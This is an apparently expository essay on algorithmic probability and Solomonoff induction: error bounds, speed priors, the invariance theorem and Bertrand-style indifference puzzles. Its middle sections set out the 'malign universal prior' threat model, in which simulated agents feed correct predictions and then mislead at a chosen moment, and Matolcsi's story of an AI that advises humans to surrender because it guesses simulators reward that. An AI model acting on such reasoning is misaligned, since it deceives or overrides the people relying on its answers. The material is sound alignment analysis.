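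*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) turns this into a theorem about individual steps. If a program is drawn from those that have printed the correct bits so far, the probability that it prints the wrong bit at step n is, up to constant factors, at least 2^-K(n) and at most 2^(2k - K(n)), where k is the length of the shortest program for the data. For a sequence of all 1s, k is tiny, so the probability is about 2^-K(n). This is below 1/n at most steps but jumps at "magic" numbers such as 2^20.

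The upper limit is much less useful for a 100-bit rule because it contains a factor of 2^200. It exceeds 1, and so doesn't constrain the probability, until n is so large that the shortest description of n takes more than 200 bits. The lower limit applies at every step, so no amount of data reduces the probability of a wrong bit to zero.

It seems absurd to be more doubtful of a sunrise on day 1,048,576 than on the days around it. *On Universal Prediction* partly defends this doubt on the grounds that simple numbers do sometimes matter. Programmers expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. The paper also argues that we seldom know exactly how many observations came before ours, and that averaging over the possible counts smooths out the jumps in doubt. The second point seems stronger, but it doesn't apply when the count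 is exact, as it is for a program that counts its own steps.

### Solomonoff's bound on errors

Solomonoff's bound limits the sum of these error probabilities over all steps. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state it for any infinite sequence that a self-delimiting program of at most k bits can compute. If e(n) is the probability of a wrong prediction at step n, given the correct bits before it, then

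e(1) + e(2) + e(3) + ... ≤ k ln 2 + a constant.

The proof takes a few lines. Let p(n) = 1 - e(n) be the probability of the correct bit at step n. Multiplying these probabilities together gives at least the prior probability of the whole sequence, and that is at least 2^-k, because the k-bit program alone contributes that much. Taking logarithms, the sum of -ln p(n) is at most k ln 2. Since 1 - p is never more than -ln p, the sum of the errors is at most k ln 2 as well. (The additional constant allows for other versions of the universal prior.)

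For a 100-bit rule, someone who draws a new program at every step from those that fit the data so far can expect at most about 69 wrong predictions over the whole infinite sequence. At most 138 steps can have an error probability above one half, and at most 6,931 can have one above 1 per cent. The theorem doesn't identify which steps these are. *On Universal Prediction* acknowledges that after a given number of observations, such totals "give no guarantee on the next instance".

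A predictor can also take a majority vote, weighted by probability, instead of drawing a program. Each wrong vote eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. If only one of N equally probable candidates were right, the majority could be wrong at most log2 N times, and *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that some sequences do cause that many errors. A 100-bit rule accounts for 2^(n-100) of the 2^n programs of n bits, so the majority can be wrong at most 100 times, however large n is, rather than the n times possible if only one program were right.

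When the data come from a random process, even a predictor that knows the probabilities will make mistakes. The bound then limits how far the predicted probabilities can be from the true ones. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the expected sum of the squared differences is at most (k ln 2)/2 plus a constant. Hutter shows in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that the number of wrong predictions is finite whenever it is finite for a predictor that knows the true distribution.

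The total bound can be a poor guide to how many errors remain. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* considers a source that repeats one picture forever. If the picture takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, the total bound allows millions of errors, yet any sensible predictor will expect the picture again after seeing it once or twice. *On Universal Prediction* bounds the errors after step n in terms of K(n) plus the number of bits needed to describe the source given the first n observations. For the repeated picture, this bound is small after one copy. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, replace the K(n) term with one that depends on how atypical the observations are for their source.

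All these limits assume that the predictor keeps discarding programs as they go wrong. If someone instead draws a single program after 1,000 bits and leaves it running, nothing corrects it, and it may stay wrong forever if it departs from the rule. *A Philosophical Treatise* cites a theorem implying that the probability of this tends to zero as the amount of data before the draw increases.

The decline may be very slow. Consider only programs that write out all the digits of t and share one alternative behaviour. After 1,000 bits, those with a switch still to come have a combined weight of about 0.0064 × 2^-s times the rule's. The coefficient falls to 0.0033 after a million bits and 0.0021 after a billion. Other ways of describing t make the decline slower than any computable rate. For instance, a program can use about k bits to specify t = BB(k), the busy beaver number, which is how long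 the slowest halting program of k bits runs before it stops.

### Typical, shortest and fastest programs

Instead of drawing a program or taking a vote, a predictor could always use the shortest program that fits, but it may then make many more errors. Each error may rule out only the program that made it, and there can be nearly 2^k programs shorter than the correct one. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove error bounds for such predictors that grow like 2^k, compared with k ln 2 for the weighted mixture of all programs.

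They show that the exponential bound can't be improved in general, using an example with N equally weighted candidates. One prints 1s forever, and each of the others prints 1s until its own switching time and then prints 0s. The true sequence is all 1s. At every step up to the last switching time, one surviving candidate prints a 0, and its description is as short as the correct candidate's. A predictor that compares the best description for each possible next bit therefore gives both bits a probability of 1/2. With 1,024 candidates, its expected number of errors is about 512. The mixture's expected number is about 6.5, because it gives a 0 a probability equal to the fraction of surviving candidates that print it.

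The example depends on equal weights. In an ordinary programming language, "print 1s for ever" is shorter than "print 1s until step 700, then 0s", so the shortest program would be right from early on. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* concludes that people who rely on shortest descriptions need to choose their candidates and prior carefully. It compares the mixture to a very large committee, which still works after a bad choice but takes more computation.

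A typical program can also output a different bit from the shortest program at a particular step. This happens, for example, if the shortest has a fifth of the probability and all the others output the opposite bit. It becomes less likely when a simple rule has generated a lot of data, because most of the probability is then on programs that continue the data in the same way.

The fastest program may be neither typical nor short. In the running example it is probably the table, which copies 1,000 bits in about 1,000 steps without calculating anything. A uniform draw ignores running time, so it almost never selects the table. The speed priors described earlier account for running time, but they usually favour the rule too. With the weight 2^-k / t, where t is now the running time, the table has a weight of about 2^-1060, while a 100-bit rule that needs a million steps has a weight of about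 2^-120.

The table can outweigh the rule if the rule is slow enough. Suppose each new bit takes as long to compute as all the earlier ones together. The first 1,000 bits then take about 2^1000 steps, the rule's weight is 2^-1100, and the table's weight is about a trillion times larger. A predictor with this prior would treat the next bit as a coin toss, even though a short rule determines it. This helps explain why Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, restrict their guarantee of good prediction to sources that a computer can estimate in polynomial time.

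### Strings, labels and scores

Solomonoff's bound counts errors on every bit of the string a program prints, but often we care only about some of the bits. A classifier, for example, gives each input a label. Bauwens and Kuznetsov write such a task as a single sequence in which each input comes before its correct label, and they count errors on the labels alone. The original bound is of little use here, because it depends on the complexity of the inputs as well as that of the classifier. In their example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones, the classifier should be fairly simple, but any realistic process for producing the films is complex.

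If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed time limit, the sum of the squared errors on the labels is provably at most about k^3 (log k)^4 times a constant that depends on the time limit, for any series of inputs. The sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, though very slowly. After N labels, it can reach a constant times log N / (log log N)^2 for some series of inputs, even if every correct label is 0.

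The difficulty arises because programs in this setting must print the inputs as well as the labels. Some input sequences are improbable under most programs that label correctly, and on those sequences the programs that print a wrong label can have a larger share. If the programs are instead given the inputs and print only the labels, the errors have a finite sum. The proof of Solomonoff's bound then works as before, because a k-bit classifier has weight at least 2^-k whatever the inputs are.

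Even this result requires feedback after every prediction. Suppose that in a fixed set of examples, the first two bits of each input are equal and the label matches them. "Copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit" then fit the examples equally well and have about the same length. On new inputs where the two bits differ, a typical program is about as likely to follow one rule as the other. More examples where the bits are equal can't separate the two rules, but a single labeled example where they differ would.

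None of these limits covers selection by a score on an open-ended task. They are limits on the number of errors, so they apply only when each step has one right answer and the predictor learns what it was. Conditioning on a score still gives each core that passes a weight of 2^-k, but different programs can pass in different ways. Suppose the test is to print 1,000 bits of which at least 500 are 1s, and that "print a thousand 1s" and "copy the next thousand bits of the program" are both 30-bit instructions. About half the programs that begin with the copying instruction pass. If these were the only programs, about a third of those that passed would print a patternless string, and the score alone wouldn't distinguish them from the rest.

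Doing well beyond the test is also hard to define. In the discussion by Lucius and colleagues, Kaarel finds it hard even for functions that return a single bit. One possible definition is doing well on similar problems that come up in practice, but a good solver of practical problems would consider where each problem came from, and the examples don't contain that information.

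## Could the programs that best predict our observations contain agents?

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the programs that best predict our observations could contain agents. He described programs that simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings decide when the output departs from the truth, whereas the programs in the previous section follow a rule up to some step and then depart from it for no particular reason. Writers on the subject call a prior "malign" if it gives programs like Christiano's enough weight to steer the predictions of anyone who relies on it.

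The argument is an informal estimate of which programs have most of the weight, and no theorem or experiment settles it. People have debated it mostly in blog posts. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the web forum LessWrong, lists ten from 2018 to 2025. Christiano wrote about the universal prior, but on a self-delimiting machine the argument applies equally to the fixed-length uniform prior, as long as the programs are long enough to hold the simulated universe.

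### The steps of the argument

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, asks how a program might predict what a particular person will type next. It could simulate the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe takes far longer, but the prior ignores running time, and the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now. So the program that simulates the universe may be the shortest of the three, even with added instructions for finding the keyboard. The program could also simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what the person types.

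Christiano's argument concerns the fourth option. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes with simple laws and run them for as long as necessary.
2. In some of these universes, agents with preferences evolve and gradually gain control of their surroundings.
3. Some of the agents discover that their laws are simple. They realise that programs containing them have weight in the universal prior, and that predictors elsewhere may use this prior to make important decisions.
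4. They work out the simplest places from which a program could read its output, and control what happens there.
5. They find a predictor they want to influence and write out the data it has already seen, so that their program survives conditioning.
6. At a chosen moment, they write a continuation that serves their own purposes.
7. Programs like this outweigh the programs that would have continued the data correctly.

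Xu illustrates the fourth premise with a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Anyone who can move iron to and from the Moon controls what the program prints. The program is complicated and has very little weight, so agents would look for simpler outputs.

A program that switches behaviour is normally longer than one that doesn't, but Xu argues that the sixth premise requires no extra bits for the switch. The agents decide to predict well first and mislead later, and their decision follows from the laws and starting conditions that the program already contains. This seems right, but the program still needs enough bits to produce the agents.

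### Counting the bits

The seventh premise concerns program length. Xu estimates how long a program that produces agents would be using Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn cells on a grid on and off. The shortest known implementation of the rules takes 6 bytes in one language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 bytes for instructions to read a particular cell at regular intervals. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu's final range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess. Xu's evidence for it is that a pattern of 10 cells can grow forever and one of 12 cells can copy itself in a related system called HighLife, but neither is close to intelligent life.

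Xu compares this with the observations of someone using the prior for an important decision, which would contain at least a million bytes of information. But the agents' program has to reproduce those observations too, so we have to count more than its 16 bytes. The agents must also choose this predictor from all those they could target. If they make a choice with probability 2^-b, the program's weight falls by the same factor as if it were b bits longer, so we can count choices in bits as well.

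The figures in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| What has to be settled | Simulating our physics directly | Going through the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions of the agents' universe | 0 | 100 |
| An output that the agents can control | 0 | 20 |
| Whether the agents try this at all | 0 | 10 |
| Laws and starting conditions of our universe | 200 | 200 |
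| Where the important predictors are, and how to read their data | 150 | 0 |
| Which of those predictors it is | 100 | 100 |
| Total bits | 450 | 430 |

With these figures, the agents' program has 2^20 (about a million) times the weight. Two rows are the same in both columns and cancel, so the conclusion depends on whether producing willing agents who control an output (130 bits) takes fewer bits than finding important predictors directly (150 bits). If a direct program could find them in 110 bits, our own physics would have about a million times the weight of the agents.

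The agents have a chance because their entry in the fifth row is zero. A program that simulates our physics could read its output from anywhere, including the middle of a star, so it needs instructions to read it from a camera. The agents don't need such instructions because they care only about places where someone is making a decision.

Xu estimates part of this advantage. The agents can concentrate on predictors whose version of the prior makes the agents' own universe simple. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion predictors meet this condition, which saves 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in 1,000 is important, ignoring the others saves another 10 bits. The total of 30 to 40 bits is less than the 128 bits for the agents' universe, so most of the saving would have to come from ignoring places with no predictor.

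The saving could be large. The observable universe has a volume of roughly 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so picking out one cubic metre takes about 268 bits. If the universe contained a trillion important predictors, picking out one of them would take only 40 bits. The agents would then save 228 bits compared with a program that numbers every cubic metre.

A direct program might be shorter than this suggests, however. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, accepts that the agents' program gets most of the location without extra bits, but points out that short laws produce intelligent life in their universe. Given those laws, it shouldn't take many more bits to specify what intelligence is, and a direct program could use the same specification to search our universe for it. The direct program therefore can't be much longer than the agents' program. It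 might be shorter, but Wyeth couldn't tell. A defender of Christiano's argument could answer that "an important predictor" is still awkward to define, whereas the agents can put their message wherever a program would find it most easily. A difference of a few dozen bits would settle the matter, and nobody can estimate these lengths that precisely.

Wei Dai, in a comment that Wyeth quotes, describes a version in which both universes have the same laws. An advanced civilisation builds a trillion physical replicas of our planet, with hidden machines that can intervene at crucial moments. If pointing to one replica takes as many bits as pointing to the real planet, each replica has about the same weight as the original, and together they outweigh it by about 40 bits. The gain is limited because the Kraft inequality prevents the weights of all the pointers into one universe from summing to more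 than 1. Enough replicas could bring their combined weight close to 1, but adding more would then gain almost nothing.

Wyeth adds that the full hypothesis has to specify when the intervention happens. As with the switching programs of the previous section, a predictor that never sees an intervention should gradually conclude that it isn't in this kind of simulation, but this may take a very long time.

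### Controlling the output

The agents can't see which part of their universe the program reads. The simplest choice might be a single cell, read from the first step onward. Reading would then start long before any agents exist, and they would have no influence over most of what the program printed.

According to Xu, Christiano answers that the direct program has the same difficulty, because a camera on Earth is also an awkward place to read from and also starts late. Only the difference in how many bits the two programs need to specify where and when to read matters, and a large starting time such as 10^1000 takes few bits to specify. The agents can also write the same message in many places at once. However, the start has to come after the agents have evolved and built their simulations, and Wyeth credits Abram Demski with noticing that pointers to such late times may be too complicated.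 The strength of this objection depends on how precisely the program has to specify the time.

### Time limits

Simulating a universe is slow, so a prior that penalizes running time should count against the agents. With the weight 2^-k / t, a universe that needs 10^60 steps to produce them loses about 199 bits, more than the entire length of Xu's Game of Life program. But simulating our own universe from the beginning is also slow, so the prior would mainly favor programs that use shortcuts and simulate neither universe.

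Xu thinks that a time penalty might reduce the agents' share, though a universe with very fast agents could still be favored. Xu also cites an argument by Evan Hubinger that fast programs aren't necessarily safe. A program might classify images quickly by searching for a neural network and then running it. Requiring a fast network could make the search take longer, so the fastest program overall might use a slower network, which would have spare computing time for other purposes.

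A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes a uniform prior over all programs of some finite length that finish within a fixed time, and argues that this prior behaves sanely because it obeys a version of Solomonoff's bound on errors. Another commenter replies that the time limit would exclude our universe as a hypothesis. The best remaining program might be a clever general predictor, found by brute force, and it might have goals of its own.

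The bound on wrong predictions doesn't rule out agents. If the shortest efficient program that predicts the data is a million bytes long, the bound allows about 5.5 million wrong predictions, and an agent may need only one wrong prediction at the right moment. The second commenter offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how such bounds could rule out agents.

### Rival agents

Simulated civilisations might not try to influence a decision if they realise that many others would try too and that their efforts might cancel out. Xu answers that weight falls exponentially with complexity, so the simplest universe whose inhabitants care about a particular decision may dominate it. If 100 universes did have equal influence, the civilisation in each could act with a probability of 1 per cent, a penalty of only 6.6 bits. But if they chose independently, exactly one would act about 37 per cent of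 the time, and two or more would act about 26 per cent of the time. Xu also suggests that they could coordinate through acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by predicting one another's choices. Wyeth doubts that this would be easy, since agents in computable universes can't compute the universal prior and so may struggle to predict their rivals.

The agents might also decide not to manipulate anyone. Manipulation uses resources, and Wyeth suspects that caring so much about other universes is a philosophical mistake. In a 2024 discussion, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that if the manipulators use the prior themselves, they would all be better off if nobody tampered with it, and each could expect others who reason the same way to make the same choice. The other participant thought tampering might be rare because sensible civilisations wouldn't trust the unfiltered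 prior. But there might also be powerful, naive civilisations worth exploiting. A few civilisations declining to take part wouldn't refute the argument, since even if only one in 1,000 takes part, the penalty is about 10 bits.

### Predicting a predictor that contains you

The discussion followed a more basic objection in nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The universal prior is uncomputable, so agents inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They can simulate someone who uses a computable approximation, but that is a different prior, and their own program may have little influence on it.

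Even an approximate simulation is circular, because the agents simulate a universe containing a predictor that runs many programs, including the one that contains the agents. Each level also has to simulate irrelevant galaxies and other programs, so the innermost copy runs much more slowly than the original. The agents can't see which of their outputs the predictor reads until long after they have produced it, when it's too late to change it.

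A commenter replies that the agents don't need a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and what the other nine will say, without fully simulating the government. Chess programs face a similar regress, since predicting an opponent's move involves predicting what the opponent expects the program to do. The commenter notes that these programs can play quite well by treating the moves furthest ahead as random.

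nostalgebraist doubts that the errors stay small. Each approximate predictor contains a cruder one, and nobody has shown what happens after many levels. In fluid dynamics, ignoring a tiny amount of friction gives completely wrong predictions about the air around a wing, because friction creates a thin layer of air that behaves differently from the rest. The approximation here could fail in a similar way.

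One way to make the circularity precise is to use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. It answers at random when no definite answer would be consistent. Suppose the agents ask which bit they will write next and then write the opposite. The only consistent answer is a fair coin toss. A commenter who raised this case suspected that any message sent through such a system would also be noise. Another disagreed, arguing that if only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, the oracle has still narrowed down the choice by 99 bits. Both wanted a formal model, and without one it is hard to tell whether the circularity is a minor technical problem or a fatal one.

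### Changing the prior

Choosing a machine on which the agents' universe is complicated may not work as a defence, and Xu invents a programming language to show why. The language is Python, except that letters and digits outside quoted text count only if the programmer types them ten times in a row. Typed directly, a program of 1,000 letters takes 10,000. But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program, so the programmer can put the 1,000 letters in quotation marks and type each only once. Typing exec's four letters ten times each and adding brackets and quotation marks takes 44 characters, for a total of 1,044. In the same way, the agents' program can include an interpreter for a language that suits it, which adds at most the length of the interpreter.

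A less predictable machine might be a better defence. Xu suggests letting precise details of our history determine which machine we use. Agents who couldn't work out those details would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain by concentrating on predictors that favour their universe. This wouldn't help against agents who can simulate our history with little computation, or who can coordinate across universes.

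A third approach is to correct what Wyeth sees as the underlying mistake. Solomonoff's predictor isn't built on the assumption that it runs on a computer inside the universe it predicts. It therefore assigns a low prior probability to its data coming from a robot's camera and not from, say, a dust cloud, which gives the agents an advantage. A "naturalised" predictor would start from the assumption that its data reach some predictor, which would remove much of the advantage that the zero in the table gives the agents. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a countermeasure to this solution. Aliens could guess the data we have seen and build many naturalised predictors, feeding each of them the same data followed by a misleading continuation. If they built enough, most predictors with our data would belong to the aliens, and a naturalised predictor would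 have to take that into account.

### Predictors that someone could build

No one can compute the universal prior, and an approximation might not have its problems. nostalgebraist argues that anyone designing a practical predictor would favour fast programs. Agents in slow simulated universes could then influence the ideal prior but not the practical one. Xu also allows that the argument may be irrelevant in the real world, but notes that Christiano makes a similar argument about the implicit prior of neural networks.

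A review below Xu's post makes the stronger claim that any sufficiently powerful AI is vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, treats hypotheses as claims about its own observations, and can work out what kinds of civilisation simple universes produce. The AI could do this by reasoning about those civilisations in general terms, without simulating them in detail, so a limit on computing time might offer little protection.

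David Matolcsi (2024) also drops the universal prior in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. In Matolcsi's story, humans ask a truthful AI whether they will later approve of going to war with their alien neighbours. The AI reasons that simulating an AI at such a moment takes little compute, so it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulators probably have values closer to the aliens'. It expects the simulators to reward surrender, so it advises the humans to surrender.

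Matolcsi's main remedy is to weigh each possibility by how much depends on the decision. Suppose the AI estimates that 999 of every 1,000 copies of this moment are simulations, but that a million times as much is at stake in the real one. The real case then gets about 99.9 per cent of the weight, and the simulators lose most of their influence. This works for choosing actions, but it doesn't change the AI's answer when someone asks only for a probability.

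Matolcsi expects none of this to matter in practice, at least in the medium term, and Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. The commenter on nostalgebraist's post who defended the logic of the argument also thought the argument was irrelevant to current AI, and expected an AI developed from a trained language model to notice manipulative hypotheses and disregard them, as people can.

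## Is there a neutral choice of programming language or of what to count?

Nobody has found a neutral language for counting programs. Müller tried to construct one in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, but proved that his method fails. The choice of language usually matters little for a predictor that keeps learning from its mistakes, but it may decide the answer when someone counts programs to get a base rate. Deciding what to count raises a similar difficulty. In Bertrand's paradox about random chords and van Fraassen's puzzle about cubes, the probability depends on which quantity is assumed to be uniformly distributed.

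### What the invariance theorem allows

In Xu's awkward version of Python, the agents' program survived a change of language by carrying an interpreter with it. The invariance theorem applies the same idea to every string. Suppose a universal machine U imitates another machine V whenever its program begins with a certain header of h bits, the translator. If p is V's shortest program for x, then the header followed by p makes U print x, so

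K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + h.

If V can also imitate U after a header of h′ bits, the same argument works in reverse. The two complexities of any x therefore differ by at most the larger of h and h′, which doesn't depend on x.

The theorem requires U to run V's programs unaltered after the header. A machine that accepts only programs with every bit repeated can still carry out any computation, but it doubles every complexity, so no constant bounds the difference.

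Under the fixed-length prior, a uniformly drawn n-bit program for U begins with the h-bit header with probability 2^-h. When it does, the remaining n - h bits are a uniformly drawn program for V. So if a share f of V's programs of length n - h behave in some way, at least a share 2^-h × f of U's programs of length n behave the same way.

This guarantee is weak. With a translator of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, the probability of an output can change by a factor of up to 2^1000, about 10^301. If 99 per cent of V's programs have some property, the theorem guarantees only that about one in 10^301 of U's programs has it. The odds between two outputs can change even more, because one may become more probable while the other becomes less so. If the translators in both directions have 1,000 bits, these odds can change by a factor of up to 2^2000.

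Large enough differences in complexity remain when the machine changes. If x has a complexity of 100 bits on V and y has 10,000, then on U the complexity of x is at most 1,100 and that of y is at least 9,000, so x is far more probable on both machines. For any pair whose complexities differ by less than 2,000 bits, the more probable string may depend on the machine.

The constant often matters little for prediction. Solomonoff's bound on wrong predictions grows with the length of the correct program, so a 1,000-bit translator raises it by at most 1000 ln 2, or about 693, which is small for a predictor that sees billions of bits. Data can't correct a base rate in this way, because people use it before they have seen the behaviour in question.

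### Looking for a natural machine

Müller shows how far a universal machine can distort one probability. Suppose s records the results of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary universal machine, s almost certainly has no short program, so its probability is about 2^-1,000,000. A rigged machine could print s if its program is the single bit 0, and run the remaining bits on the ordinary machine if its program starts with 1. The rigged machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2. Every other string has exactly half its former probability, so tests on any string except s would show a difference of only one bit.

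Most people would call the rigged machine unnatural, and Müller looked for a mathematical basis for that judgment. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one, because the translator has to contain s. Perhaps unnatural machines are, in general, the ones that other machines need many bits to imitate.

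To turn this into a measure, Müller uses a random walk. A machine that has read part of its program behaves like a new machine whose programs are the possible remaining bits. The walk starts at a universal machine and follows the machines it becomes as it reads random bits, avoiding any bit that would leave it unable to imitate all the others. If the walk settled into visiting each machine a fixed share of the time, those shares could be used as weights to average a string's probability over all machines. The result would not depend on choosing a particular machine.

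The walk never settles into a stable distribution over machines. Müller constructs an infinite sequence of universal machines in which the first reads one bit, the second two bits, the third three, and so on. If a machine reads only zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise, it turns into the next one in the sequence. A walk that starts at the first machine stays in the sequence forever with probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × ..., which is about 0.29. Since the walk may never come back, its long-run share of visits to any given machine is zero, so these shares can't serve as weights for an average.

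A second proof shows a deeper obstacle. Changing what a machine prints by a computable one-to-one rule, such as swapping 0s and 1s, produces another machine. The set of all universal machines contains every such variant, and the walk treats them alike. A string would therefore need the same probability as each of the infinitely many strings that some rule could turn it into, which is impossible unless that probability is zero.

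Müller does find smaller sets of machines that have well-defined weights. In one, every machine resets to a particular universal machine whenever a particular string appears in its input. But someone has to choose both the machine and the string, and renaming the outputs of every machine in the set gives another set that works just as well. Müller concludes that no similar method could remove the dependence on the machine. In physics, for example, the complexity of a box of gas depends on which of many ways one uses to encode the positions and speeds of its particles as strings.

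The conclusion seems right for methods that treat all encodings alike. It doesn't apply to someone with an independent reason to prefer one encoding, but their choice then rests on that reason rather than on the mathematics. Authors usually just pick a machine. *Law without law* (2017), which builds an account of physics on algorithmic probability, proves the invariance inequalities and then fixes an arbitrary universal machine for all later definitions.

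### Priors that evidence doesn't correct

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad choice of machine can do lasting damage to an agent that both predicts and acts. The paper is about AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI uses a universal prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1.

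One of Leike and Hutter's examples concerns an agent that chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, and is scored only on its first m steps. Their machine reads the first m bits of its program as a mask and reverses the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. All masks are equally probable, so the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions, whatever the agent does. AIXI therefore assigns the same value to every way of behaving. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this machine is unnatural. It has no program of m bits or fewer, so the translator is at least m bits long, and the example fails if the agent is scored on more steps while the machine stays the same.

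Their other example, the "dogmatic prior", does not require such an enormous translator. It can be built around any computable policy, meaning a rule for selecting actions, such as "always choose 0". The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. If this environment has 99 per cent of the weight and the ordinary universal prior has the remaining 1 per cent, the expected reward from deviating is at most about 0.01, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more reward than that from doing so.

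Obeying also prevents the agent from learning that the threat is empty. Both hypotheses predict the same observations for an obedient agent, so their weights never change. The two priors are close by the standard of the invariance theorem. Shrinking the ordinary prior to 1 per cent adds less than seven bits to description lengths, and describing the dogmatic environment on an ordinary machine takes only the policy and some fixed instructions.

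Leike and Hutter use these priors to show that a standard measure of intelligence, an agent's average reward over all environments, depends entirely on the machine. With a suitable machine, any computable policy can score close to the maximum, and AIXI can score close to the minimum if it plans with a different prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can alleviate the problem. In Thompson sampling, for instance, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were real. In about one draw in 100, the agent would get an environment without the threat, and by acting on it would usually find out that the threat was empty.

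Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem because it receives the correct bit after every prediction, whatever it predicted. Someone estimating what a program will do outside its test is in a position more like AIXI's. All the programs that passed the test fit the evidence so far, so only the prior distinguishes between them.

### Chords and cubes

Choosing a language is one case of a general difficulty with the principle of indifference. The best-known illustration comes from the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

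One can draw a random chord by picking its two endpoints at random on the circumference, by picking a random point on a radius and drawing the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, or by picking a random point inside the circle and drawing the chord with that point as its midpoint. Each method spreads probability evenly over something, and each gives a different answer. The last column of the table shows how often the chord is nearly as long as a diameter.

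| What one picks uniformly | Longer than the triangle's side | Longer than 99.9% of the diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Two endpoints on the circle | 1/3 | 2.8% |
| A point on a radius | 1/2 | 4.5% |
| A midpoint inside the circle | 1/4 | 0.2% |

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory is an even simpler example. The factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we know nothing else about it. If all side lengths are equally probable, the probability that a cube has sides of 50 centimetres or less is 1/2. Each face of such a cube has an area of at most a quarter of a square metre, so if all face areas up to one square metre are equally probable, the probability is 1/4. If all volumes are equally probable, it is 1/8.

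The programming language determines how many of the 2^n strings of n bits produce each behaviour. Renaming the strings doesn't change the uniform distribution over them, but changing the language can change the distribution over behaviours, just as switching a uniform prior from lengths to volumes changes the probabilities. For any distribution over outputs whose probabilities are multiples of 2^-n, one can build a machine whose n-bit programs produce exactly that distribution. Requiring the machine to be universal hardly helps, since a small share of its programs is enough to run every other computation. Even natural choices of programming language can lead to opposite results, as lambda terms and combinators do on whether most large programs finish.

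*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects the principle of indifference altogether. The principle seems to work for coins and dice, but dice land on each face a sixth of the time because people make them to do so. If one applies the principle to the angles at which dice come to rest, it gives a wrong answer, because dice almost never stop on a corner. It also gives any event a probability of 1/2 if one counts only the possibilities that it happens and that it doesn't.

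### Are programs basic enough?

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes a restriction that would avoid many of these contradictions. As Belrose and Pope describe it (they don't accept it), indifference should apply only to the variables that are basic in the order of explanation. If X causes or explains Y, one may be indifferent about X but not about Y.

Under Huemer's rule, the answer in the cube factory would depend on how the cubes are made. If a worker sets the side length on a dial and cuts each cube to fit, the length explains the volume, and the answer is 1/2. If the factory pours a varying amount of molten metal and shapes it into a cube, the volume explains the length, and the answer is 1/8. To apply the rule, we would need to find out which process the factory uses.

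Programs are plausibly more basic than outputs, because running a program causes its output. In the four-bit toy language, the rule would therefore favour a probability of 1/2 for a one-bit output over the 1/5 that comes from counting outputs. If someone chose each bit of a program by tossing a coin and then ran the program on a known machine, the uniform prior over programs would be correct.

But people write, evolve or train almost all the programs they care about, rather than generating them by coin tosses. In a neural network, the final parameters explain the behaviour, but the starting parameters, training examples and training procedure explain the final parameters. Huemer's rule would then apply the uniform distribution to something earlier than the finished program, and the resulting distribution over finished programs need not be close to uniform.

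The rule also doesn't help when neither of two descriptions explains the other. Suppose a wheel takes between one and two seconds per turn. The probability that it takes less than 1.5 seconds is 1/2 if all durations are equally probable and 2/3 if all speeds are. Neither the duration nor the speed causes the other. The same problem arises with two programming languages whose programs can be translated into each other. A program's text in Python doesn't explain its text in C, so the rule doesn't determine which language's programs to treat as equally probable.

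### Would almost any sample space do?

The LessWrong post *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) applies Bertrand's puzzle to arguments about AI. People sometimes argue that an AI far more capable than humans could have a vast range of goals, that few of these are compatible with our survival, and that the AI's goals would therefore probably be incompatible with it. The post replies that "random" means nothing until we know how the sampling works. Counting goals is like measuring countries on a map, because the apparent proportions depend on the choice of projection. A Mercator map, for example, makes Greenland look almost as big as Africa.

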